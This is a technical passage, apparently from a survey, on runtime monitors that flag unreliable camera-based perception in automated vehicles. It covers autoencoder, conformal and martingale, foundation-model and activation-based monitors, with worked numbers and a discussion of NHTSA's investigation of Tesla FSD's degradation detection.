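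Engineers can train a model of normal motion instead of writing rules for it. In 2021 Feng and Easwaran combined optical flow with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct it. After training on ordinary driving, the network represents unfamiliar movements less well than familiar ones, and the monitor uses this difference to detect unusual motion. It can catch a car cutting in sharply, which is a real event in an undamaged video. The method is therefore partly a detector of unfamiliar scenes and, like other learned detectors of this kind, can raise an alarm at a harmless but rare movement, such as the brushes in a car wash.

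### Dirt on the camera of a taxiing aircraft

The blocked-lens check in the table treats all parts of the picture alike. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, designed a monitor that also takes into account where the dirt is. Their system steers an aircraft along a runway in a flight simulator. A network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer.

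A statistical tool first started many simulated runs from different positions and headings, concentrating on cases near the boundary between success and failure. In clear conditions at 9 a.m., almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50. Starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right. With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Early-morning images were darker than the training images, and at 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the view. The afternoon images were bright and clear, so a check of brightness and blur would have passed them.

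The tool then placed a black square on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made no difference in many positions, but it created a high risk of failure near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The authors suspect that the network uses the area near the wheel to find the centreline, but they note that the high-risk regions depend strongly on how the network was trained. Retraining the network would therefore require a new risk map, even though the monitor examines only the image.

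At runtime, conventional software marks the blocked parts of the image and adds up their area, weighted by the risk map. In the pedestrian detector, dirt covering 2% of the image might have a weight of 0.1 in the sky and 1 over the road ahead. The risk values would be 0.2 and 2, so with a threshold of 1, only the dirt over the road would raise an alarm.

A temporal-logic monitor then decides whether the blockage lasts. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order and duration, which a program can check automatically as data arrives. One of the study's rules, for the heading error *he*, is

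(−10° ≤ he ≤ 10°) ∨ ¬H[2s](he < −10° ∨ he > 10°).

The symbol ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and H[2s] means "throughout the last two seconds". The rule is broken only if the heading error has been more than 10 degrees throughout the last two seconds, so a brief jump in the network's output raises no alarm. Another rule limits such jumps to three in 20 seconds to catch intermittent faults. The blockage monitor checks persistence in the same way and also considers other conditions, so that taxiing after dark does not count as a blocked lens. An alarm can switch control to a fallback, such as a simpler position estimate or a stop and a call to a remote operator.

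He and colleagues argue that a monitor reacting to every spot above a certain size would cause many false alarms, which is plausible given how many positions were harmless. They demonstrate the design of their own monitor but report no detection or false alarm rate for it. A black square is also easier to find than real dirt, which is often translucent and out of focus.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

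The most prominent dispute about an input monitor on public roads concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a monitor that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a degradation detection system. The monitor is meant to recognise when something impairs the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

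NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 in response to four crash reports. It aimed to assess whether FSD detects reduced visibility and responds appropriately, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla's updates had changed. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is required before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters.

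NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six more incidents for analysis. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, but NHTSA has not shown that the monitors fail in all of them.

NHTSA reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency concludes that the evidence raises concerns about both the original monitor and its later update. It has not determined that either is defective, and it still calls the failure an "alleged defect" in its letters.

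Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update to the monitor, or to which vehicles.

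Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. Some of its public statements claim more. NHTSA cites a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. Outsiders can see only part of Tesla's case. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks the agency to withhold marked parts of the company's reply to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

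The monitor's detection rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because they exclude cases where it warned the driver in time and the driver took over. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, asks for the missing figures. It names two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and requests the number of true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for each, along with the alarm threshold. It also asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. The agency could use these figures to calculate detection and false alarm rates like those in the table of 10,000 frames, provided that Tesla's test data resembles the conditions in the crashes.

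NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured after the obstruction first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. An alarm half a second before impact would count as a detection in a frame-by-frame test, even though the driver would have no time to react.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more misses. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks why Tesla made this change and what tests it ran on drivers' ability to notice the alert. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver looking elsewhere may miss it.

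Tesla originally had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about unnecessary braking. The alarm counts for the two monitors were still due in August. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as under way.

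## Checking whether the input resembles the training data

A frame can be sharp, fresh and undamaged and still show something the detector's training images lacked, such as a flooded street. Monitors for out-of-distribution inputs learn what normal frames look like and measure how much each new frame differs from them. The monitors described here use only the camera image, not the detector's boxes or activations, so a team can build one for a detector bought from a supplier if it has images similar to those the supplier used for training.

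### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

An autoencoder like the one in the motion monitor described earlier can also learn what single pictures normally look like. It compresses each picture into a list of numbers too short to describe every possible picture, so it learns mainly the features that ordinary road scenes share. After training, it usually rebuilds a picture of an ordinary street fairly well and a picture of a flooded street badly.

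An engineer can turn this into a monitor in four steps:

1. Collect frames from normal driving and set some drives aside as the calibration set.
2. Train the autoencoder on the remaining frames, so that each rebuilt picture x′ comes as close as possible to the original x.
3. Run the autoencoder on the calibration set and record the reconstruction error of each frame, e = (1/N) × Σ (x_i − x′_i)², where N is the number of pixel values.
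4. Sort these errors and choose a threshold. With 10,000 calibration frames, a threshold between the 9,900th and the 9,901st error flags 1% of them.

In operation, the monitor reconstructs every frame and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the threshold. The calibration set should consist of whole drives. If the engineer instead picks frames at random, almost every calibration frame is nearly identical to a training frame. The calibration errors come out too low, and the monitor later raises more false alarms than planned.

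### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested an early monitor of this kind, SelfOracle, in a driving simulator. They trained three published networks that steer a car from camera images on three tracks in the simulator's default conditions. They then added darkness, rain, snow or fog, or darkness combined with one kind of weather, and varied the intensity over 60-second cycles. Each network drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, including the default, for a total of 72 runs. The simulator recorded every time the car hit something or left the road.

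SelfOracle sets its threshold without a calibration set. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors on the training images and calculates the threshold from the fitted curve. In one example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038, and the threshold for 1% false alarms is about 0.065. SelfOracle also averages the error over several recent frames so that one odd frame does not cause an alarm.

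The recordings were divided into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. An alarm counted as a detection only if it fell in the window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before a crash or a departure from the road. The table gives the results for a variational autoencoder, one of the two best types for detection.

| Intended false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, default conditions |
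|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% of windows | 4.6% of windows |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% of windows | 0.2% of windows |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a 1% false alarm rate in default conditions, but its results show a rate of 4.6% at that threshold. With three-second windows, that is roughly 55 false alarms an hour. The stricter threshold reduces this to two or three an hour, close to the limit of one per hour for unfamiliar inputs in the requirements table, but misses nearly half of the failures.

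Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle warned of crashes up to six seconds ahead, and that prediction became only slightly harder as the warning time grew. They advise caution about this result because the test tracks had a fairly high level of disturbance throughout, so SelfOracle may have responded to rain that had been falling for some time rather than to anything that made a crash imminent.

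Rain, snow and darkness also alter the whole picture, so a monitor that averages over all pixels is well suited to detecting them. A distant pedestrian in unusual clothing might cover 1,200 pixels in a frame of one million. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.5 in every one of those pixels would raise the average squared error by 0.0003. That is about 1% of the gap between the normal error and the threshold in the example above, so such a pedestrian would almost never trigger an alarm.

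### Turning a score into a p-value

A fixed threshold treats a frame just above it the same as a frame far beyond it. Conformal anomaly detection converts the score into a p-value, which expresses how rare such a high score is among normal frames. The monitor first computes a score for the new frame, such as its reconstruction error. It then counts the calibration scores that are at least as high. If there are k of these among n calibration scores,

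p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

With 999 calibration scores, 4 of them at least as high as the new one, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the new frame as a member of the group. If the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration frames, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being in the top five. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 therefore flags at most 1% of normal frames on average, whichever score the engineer chooses.

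This guarantee does not cover the detection of abnormal frames. A score made of random numbers would also satisfy it, but would flag only 1% of those frames. The guarantee also limits alarms on familiar inputs, whereas the false alarm rate counts alarms on correct outputs. If the detector works well in snow that was absent from its training images, every alarm about that snow is false, and the 1% limit does not apply to those alarms.

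The size of the calibration set also limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. With 999 calibration scores, p can never fall below 0.001. At 30 frames per second, an alarm set at that value would flag about 108 normal frames an hour. An alarm that judges each frame separately would need at least 107,999 calibration frames to reduce this to one an hour.

### Adding up weak evidence

Several mildly unusual frames can be stronger evidence than one very unusual frame. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine p-values with a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The p-values of normal frames spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler bets that they will be small. Each p-value multiplies the money by

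b × p^(b−1),

where b is a number between 0 and 1. For evenly spread p-values this factor averages exactly 1, so the money has no tendency to grow.

With b = 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the money by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 2.24. Ten p-values of 0.5 shrink a starting sum of 1 to 0.03. Ten of 0.05 raise it to 3,125, although none of them would trigger an alarm at 0.01. Since nobody knows the best b in advance, the authors average over all of them:

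M = ∫₀¹ ∏ b × p_k^(b−1) db,

where the product runs over the p-values p_1 to p_N.

The paper's p-values omit the added 1s. A frame stranger than every calibration frame then has p = 0, which makes M infinite, so an engineer who copies the method should include the 1s.

Cai and Koutsoukos built two monitors on this principle. One uses a variational autoencoder, which assigns each frame a range of possible codes instead of a single one. The monitor draws N codes for a frame, rebuilds N versions of it, obtains a p-value for each and computes M. A cumulative sum then carries the evidence from frame to frame:

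S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ).

The allowance δ pulls S back towards zero in normal driving, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. In one of the paper's settings, δ is 6 and τ is 156. Consecutive frames with log M = 20 would each add 14 to S, and S would pass the threshold after 12 frames.

The other monitor uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network to map every normal image close to one central point. An image's score is its squared distance from that point, and this gives one p-value per frame. The monitor computes M from the last N frames and raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold, without using a cumulative sum.

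They tested both in a simulated emergency-braking system. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller braked from a starting speed between 90 and 100 km/h. The training images contained rain only up to level 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Within that range, the network's average error was 0.56 metres. In one episode with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 metres and the braking car crashed.

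In 92 of the 200 test episodes, the rain went beyond level 20. Both monitors detected all 92 in every setting and raised false alarms in at most two of the other 108. The average delay after the rain passed level 20 was between 12 and 21 frames, or about 0.6 to 1 second at the simulation's 20 frames per second. The running example allows one second for unfamiliar inputs, so only the faster settings would fit comfortably.

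Those false alarm figures are based on very little driving. The authors describe a normal episode lasting seven seconds, and 108 episodes of that length would total about 13 minutes, far too short to establish a rate of one false alarm per hour. The authors also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay under 25 frames. They don't mention using separate episodes for that search, which may have made the results look better.

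Processing times differ widely. On a desktop graphics card, the SVDD monitor took about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 19 milliseconds with five rebuilt versions, 37 with ten and 75 with twenty, while the network it monitored took about 4. In the running example, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the autoencoder would fall behind with ten or more versions.

### Why video strains the method

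The p-value argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration frames and the new frames is equally probable. Frames picked at random from many separate drives satisfy this, but successive video frames don't, because each looks almost the same as the one before. Suppose the car follows a brightly painted lorry, and the first frame showing it gives p = 0.05. The next nine frames show the same lorry and give about the same value. The martingale multiplies the evidence from all ten frames as if they were independent and reaches thousands, although the car has met only one unusual lorry.

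Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the problem and limit how much evidence can build up. The SVDD monitor uses a short sliding window, on the assumption that frames within it differ mainly by noise. They concede that the p-values are still not guaranteed to be independent or uniformly distributed. The autoencoder monitor takes its N p-values from reconstructions of a single frame, but these share whatever is unusual about that frame, so the p-values are not independent either. Both monitors depend on thresholds chosen by experiment, and the formal limit on false alarms no longer applies.

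An engineer can recover much of the guarantee by calibrating on stretches of driving instead of frames. The engineer takes one minute from each of 999 separate normal drives, records the highest value of S in each minute, and sets τ to the highest of the 999 values. If the car drives in similar conditions, S exceeds τ in a new minute with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, or about one false alarm in 17 hours. This method sets a higher threshold, so detection is slower.

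### Familiar scenes that fail and strange scenes that work

An input monitor does not measure where a particular detector is weak. The frame with the man in the grey jacket would get the same low score if a better detector found him, so no threshold can make the monitor catch this detector's failure to find him.

A second experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos shows the opposite error. Black lines painted on a simulated road misled a steering network, and the method detected the lines in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether the images alone could be used to predict which lines would cause a crash. Schotschneider and colleagues write that input monitors work well on obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones.

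A score can also rise because of details that have nothing to do with the task. In one normal braking episode, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign poorly, and the p-values dropped until the car had passed it. In the slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos proposes multiplying the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that influence the network's output. This would reduce the effect of the sign, but it requires access to the monitored network, so the engineer would have to update the monitor after retraining the network.

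### Features from large pretrained models

Several recent monitors reuse large vision models instead of training from scratch on only the engineer's own images, because these models have already learned from far more varied collections. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) passed each frame through an unmodified model of this kind to get 512 to 1,536 numbers, called features. They then modelled how the features of the training images are distributed. A new frame counts as unfamiliar if its features lie where training images are rare.

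The simplest check compares a frame's features with the average features of all training images, which takes almost no time once the frame's features have been computed. The most complex uses a normalizing flow, a network that reversibly transforms the features into a standard bell-shaped distribution, so the monitor can calculate how probable they are.

The best overall combination was a flow with the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from written descriptions. The familiar images came from the street-scene dataset Cityscapes. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images this monitor missed with its threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

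| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road (Lost and Found dataset) | 16% |
| Artificial objects inserted into street scenes | 2% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% |

An encoder of the same design trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, missed 44% of the real obstacles. Seven established methods that read the monitored network itself missed between 43% and 97%. The encoder's size accounts for some of that advantage. When the encoder came from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and had the same basic design as the monitored network, the misses rose to at least 36%.

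The results also depended on how the monitor modelled the features. When it compared features only with the average, it missed over half of the obstacles using Grounding DINO and 27% using a larger CLIP encoder. This simple comparison with the larger CLIP encoder is therefore attractive where computing time is limited.

A monitor that accepts 95% of familiar images flags the other 5%, which is 5,400 frames an hour at 30 frames per second. A car would need to accumulate evidence over time before acting on the monitor's output.

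Keser and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar images cause more errors. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel and ran them on Indian street scenes. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised one network's score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 43.6% to 49.4%. Familiarity therefore helps somewhat in predicting errors, but discarding three-quarters of the images raised the score by less than six percentage points.

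Near-perfect detection figures are suspect because the monitor may be detecting differences between cameras instead of anomalies. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional anomaly detector that separated clean roads from damaged ones almost perfectly. They attribute this largely to the two sets of pictures coming from different cameras and places. The same may explain why several of the monitors that Keser and colleagues tested detected Indian street scenes almost flawlessly.

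Running time depends on the encoder's size and the image resolution. *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling* (2026), which concerns cameras aimed at the driver, cites 57.9 milliseconds per frame for a compact CLIP-type encoder on an iPhone 12 Pro Max. At that speed, a monitor could check every other frame of the running example. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a study of industrial inspection, uses the smallest version of the vision model DINOv3, with 21 million weights. According to the paper, larger versions would probably detect more but need more time and memory.

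*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) uses small DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders to mark unfamiliar pixels, so a car could ignore an odd object on the pavement. On an embedded computer, its main setting for railway scenes reduces images to 640 pixels, from a maximum of 1,792. A distant person 45 pixels tall at the higher resolution would be 16 pixels at the lower one.

Monitors can use vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, to assess a scene by its meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a monitor by Greer and Trivedi in which engineers state the scenarios of interest in words, such as clear, bright and open roads. Runwal and colleagues asked a model with seven billion weights whether a driving scene was "Normal" or an "Anomaly". This checks whether the scene is normal for a road, rather than whether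 it resembles the training data.

After optimisation, each answer took 0.49 seconds on a high-end desktop graphics card, down from about 25 seconds. On practice videos for the British hazard perception test, the model detected 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases, so only 38% of its alarms were correct. The paper counts its 80% target as met, but the 83% it reports comes from still photographs of road damage. Compressing the weights to four bits in one common format saved only 0.05 seconds per answer on video and cut detection to 7 of 66 hazards. On the photographs, the same format had worked about as well as a less compressed one.

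The model also needs five frames taken one second apart, so it could not react to a person who steps out from behind a van. Runwal and colleagues intend it for hazards that develop over seconds and say it must not be the only safety layer.

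## Monitoring the network's activations

Activation monitors read the detector's intermediate values, so two detectors can trigger different alarms on the same frame. If the man in the grey jacket causes unusual activity inside this detector, the monitor may catch the error even though the scene is ordinary. However, the engineer needs access to the hidden layers, which some suppliers do not provide.

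### On/off patterns

The activation-pattern monitor that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 works as follows:

1. Choose a layer near the output that uses ReLU, and choose which of its neurons to watch.
2. Run the training images through the finished network and keep those it classifies correctly.
3. For each of these images, write 1 for every watched neuron with an activation above zero and 0 for every other.
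4. Store the resulting patterns separately for each class.
5. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.
6. In operation, look up the class the network predicts and raise an alarm if its set does not contain the current pattern.

Suppose the monitor checks four neurons and has stored 1011 and 1001 for "pedestrian". A new detection produces 0011, which differs from 1011 in one position and from 1001 in two. With γ = 0 the monitor raises an alarm, and with γ = 1 it does not. Enlarging the set has a large effect with so few neurons, since γ = 1 accepts 8 of the 16 possible patterns and γ = 2 accepts 14. With 40 neurons, only 820 other patterns out of about 1.1 trillion are within distance 2 of a single stored pattern.

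A list of patterns could become very long, so Cheng and colleagues store each set in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one position at a time and leaves out tests that make no difference. For the set containing 1011 and 1001, the diagram checks that the first position is 1, the second is 0 and the fourth is 1, and skips the third. A lookup takes at most one step per monitored neuron. The diagrams become impractical beyond roughly 200 neurons, so in large layers the monitor can cover only some of the neurons.

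Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They reported how many images raised an alarm and what share of the alarms were justified. The table converts their digit results into detection and false alarm rates per 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 119.

| γ | Detected errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
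| 0 | 82 of 119 (69%) | 684 of 9,881 (6.9%) |
| 1 | 44 of 119 (37%) | 157 of 9,881 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 19 of 119 (16%) | 41 of 9,881 (0.4%) |

The paper emphasises that the monitor with γ = 2 rarely raises an alarm and that nearly a third of its alarms are justified. But the monitor also misses 84% of the errors, and at 30 images per second it would still raise about 450 false alarms an hour.

For traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign, using 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. It raised an alarm on 33% of the images with γ = 0 and on 4.6% with γ = 3, where 55% of the alarms were justified. The published percentages match a set of 240 images, in which γ = 3 would give 11 alarms, 6 of them justified. Six images are too few to establish a detection rate. They also tried the method on a network that selects the car ahead on a motorway, but gave no rates for it.

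Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because an alarm always means that the pattern is new. But the network can still answer correctly when the pattern is new, as it did in 684 of the 766 alarms on digits with γ = 0.

### Boxes around the training values

An on/off pattern doesn't show how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the smallest and largest value of each neuron for each class. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron (unrelated to the boxes a detector draws around people), and the monitor raises an alarm when the current values fall outside it.

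Suppose two training images of pedestrians give the values (0.2, 1.0) and (0.4, 1.4). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 for the first neuron and from 1.0 to 1.4 for the second. A new detection with the values (0.3, 1.7) triggers an alarm because its second value is 0.3 above the range. The on/off monitor would not raise one, because both neurons are on in all three cases.

The on/off monitor is better than the box monitor at detecting unusual combinations of active neurons. If the training values are (0, 5) and (5, 0), the box runs from 0 to 5 in both dimensions and includes (5, 5), although the two neurons were never active together. The on/off monitor has stored only 01 and 10, so with γ = 0 it raises an alarm when both neurons are active (11).

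Henzinger and colleagues reduce such empty space with k-means clustering, which divides the training values into k groups of nearby points. They fit a separate box to each group, and the monitor accepts a point if any box for the predicted class contains it. In the example, two groups would give two boxes, neither of which contains (5, 5). The program increases k until adding another group brings little improvement.

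The researchers trained classifiers on some of the classes in four image collections and used the rest as unknown objects. On handwritten digits, they compared boxes in four layers with a more precise shape in one layer. The more precise shape also limits how pairs of neurons can vary together. The boxes detected more unknown digits with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the other shape.

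Boxes were also faster than decision diagrams. Checking 10,000 digits took 2 seconds with boxes covering four layers and 17 seconds with a diagram covering one layer of 40 neurons. With 84 neurons, the diagram exhausted the computer's 8 gigabytes of memory. The paper's headline comparison gives 8 seconds for building the boxes and 48 for building the diagram, but the 8 seconds exclude about 159 seconds of clustering, which is done only once. On/off monitors have since become faster too. In their later tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a 2023 version that stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

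A box monitor never raises an alarm on an image used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues therefore treat false alarms as a sign of too little data. In their view, once new images of known classes no longer enlarge the boxes, every alarm is genuine. To simulate this, they enlarged the boxes to cover the test images of known classes, which eliminated the false alarms and barely reduced detection of unknown classes. But an engineer cannot add images from future drives in advance, and it is hard to know when new images of pedestrians will no longer enlarge the boxes.

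In the meantime, the engineer can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. In one experiment with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging them by 9% removed all false alarms. It is harder to notice when a box is too wide. Because a box depends on the most extreme values, one mislabelled or very odd training image can widen it enough to let errors through.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also builds boxes from the network's wrong decisions. The monitor accepts the network's answer if the new point lies only in boxes from correct decisions, returns "uncertain" if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects the answer otherwise. In the running example, the car could respond to "uncertain" by requiring radar agreement before braking hard. Many uncertain verdicts indicate that the boxes are too large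 or that the watched layer does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

To measure how much empty space clustering removes, they also divide the single large box into equal cells and count those that the smaller boxes touch. In their example with five points, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. Before running the monitor on any test images, an engineer can use this percentage to help choose the number of clusters.

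Boxes are also used in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program cannot do certain things. Proving anything about every possible camera image is usually infeasible. As the tutorial explains, an engineer can instead try to prove that the later layers never produce a dangerous output as long as the watched layer's values stay inside the box. The monitor then checks during driving that they do. For the proof, someone must define "dangerous" in terms of the network's output, which is difficult when the danger is a missed pedestrian.

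### Typical values and distances

Boxes treat every value inside the range alike, however rare it was in training. A Gaussian monitor instead records each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and measures how far the current value x lies from the mean:

z = (x − μ)/σ.

If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them have a z between −3 and 3. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any neuron leaves that range would still cause many false alarms. With 100 independent neurons, it would raise one on about 24% of ordinary inputs. In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues therefore allowed a small number of violations. If the monitor allows two, the false-alarm rate in this example falls to about 0.3%.

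Real activations often don't follow a bell curve. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious basis, since it holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Under this inequality, up to one in nine ordinary values (11%) could violate a limit set at three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% under a bell curve.

Checking neurons one at a time also misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how neurons vary together:

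D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x and μ are now lists of values for all the neurons, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair varies together. Take two neurons with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) have equally ordinary values when each neuron is considered alone. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6.7, so a threshold of 3 would flag only the second.

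The usual version computes one mean per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes. It works poorly if, for example, the activations for pedestrians form two separate groups, one for people standing and one for people sitting in wheelchairs, because the mean lies between the groups. A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about shape. It stores the training activations and measures the distance to the closest ones, but its memory use grows with the training data.

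*Into the Unknown* (2020) criticises pattern and box monitors for giving only a yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Its own monitor uses a distance. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, people label the inputs it flags, and then both the network and the monitor are updated. Labelling is too slow to use while a car is driving, but a development team could use the method between software releases.

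Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, also give box monitors a graded score. The score is the number of values that fall outside their ranges in the best-fitting box. If one value out of a thousand is just beyond its limit, the score is 1, while a very unusual input might score 200. When the network's prediction is uncertain, they average the classes' scores, weighted by the class probabilities. For example, if "pedestrian" has a probability of 60% and a score of 10, and "cyclist" has a probability of 40% and a score of 40, the result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22.

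Their method can also monitor convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a map of responses called a channel. The monitor reduces each channel to three numbers: its smallest value, largest value and the share of positions with values above zero. Separate limits for every position would cause an alarm just because a familiar object had moved.

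### From image classifiers to object detectors

All these monitors were first developed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. A pedestrian detector may report eight people in one frame, so an alarm for the whole frame would not show which detection is doubtful.

*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts box monitors to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. The detector first proposes up to 1,000 regions that might contain an object. It then computes 1,024 activations for each region and uses them to choose a class and adjust the object's bounding box. The monitor checks these activations separately for each detected object. It uses up to 8,000 activation boxes per class, enlarged until they accept 95% of the familiar objects.

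The team trained detectors on two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, with three designs for the early layers. They then tested the detectors on objects outside the trained classes, taken from three other image collections. This gave 18 comparisons between the box monitor and VOS, an established method that requires retraining the detector and models each class as a single bell-shaped cluster. The team measured the share of unknown objects that each monitor wrongly accepted. The box monitor beat VOS by more than 10% in 14 comparisons and was worse in one or two, depending on how large a difference counts.

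The monitor added little computing time, although Schotschneider and colleagues write that activation monitors often need a lot of computing power. On KITTI, processing took 41.1 milliseconds with the monitor and 40.8 without it, an increase of 0.7%. Even without the monitor, the detector would be too slow for the running example, which has only 33 milliseconds per frame.

As with the input monitors set to accept 95% of familiar images, this threshold would cause thousands of false alarms an hour, so the car should not discard a box because of one rejection. It could track the person across frames and require radar confirmation only if most of the last 15 detections were rejected. These detections are not independent, so the engineer has to measure the resulting false alarm rate on recorded drives.

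*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) also treats each object separately, applying a statistical test to each detection from Faster R-CNN. Its experiments use confidence thresholds of about 0.40 on BDD100K and 0.57 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Because each object is tested separately, the limit on false alarms applies to each object, not to the whole frame. With a 1% limit and eight people in view, about 8% of frames would contain at least one false alarm if the false alarms were independent.

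Single-stage detectors divide the image into a grid and predict the objects centred in each cell, rather than producing a separate list of activations for each proposed region. Wu and colleagues suggest one monitor per cell, a method they call brute-force. Each monitor would need enough pedestrians in its cell to build its boxes, but people rarely appear in the cells that cover the sky. In 2022, Hashemi and colleagues extended their Gaussian method to a single-stage detector, PolyYOLO, and tested it on pictures from other sources and on images with random or adversarial noise.

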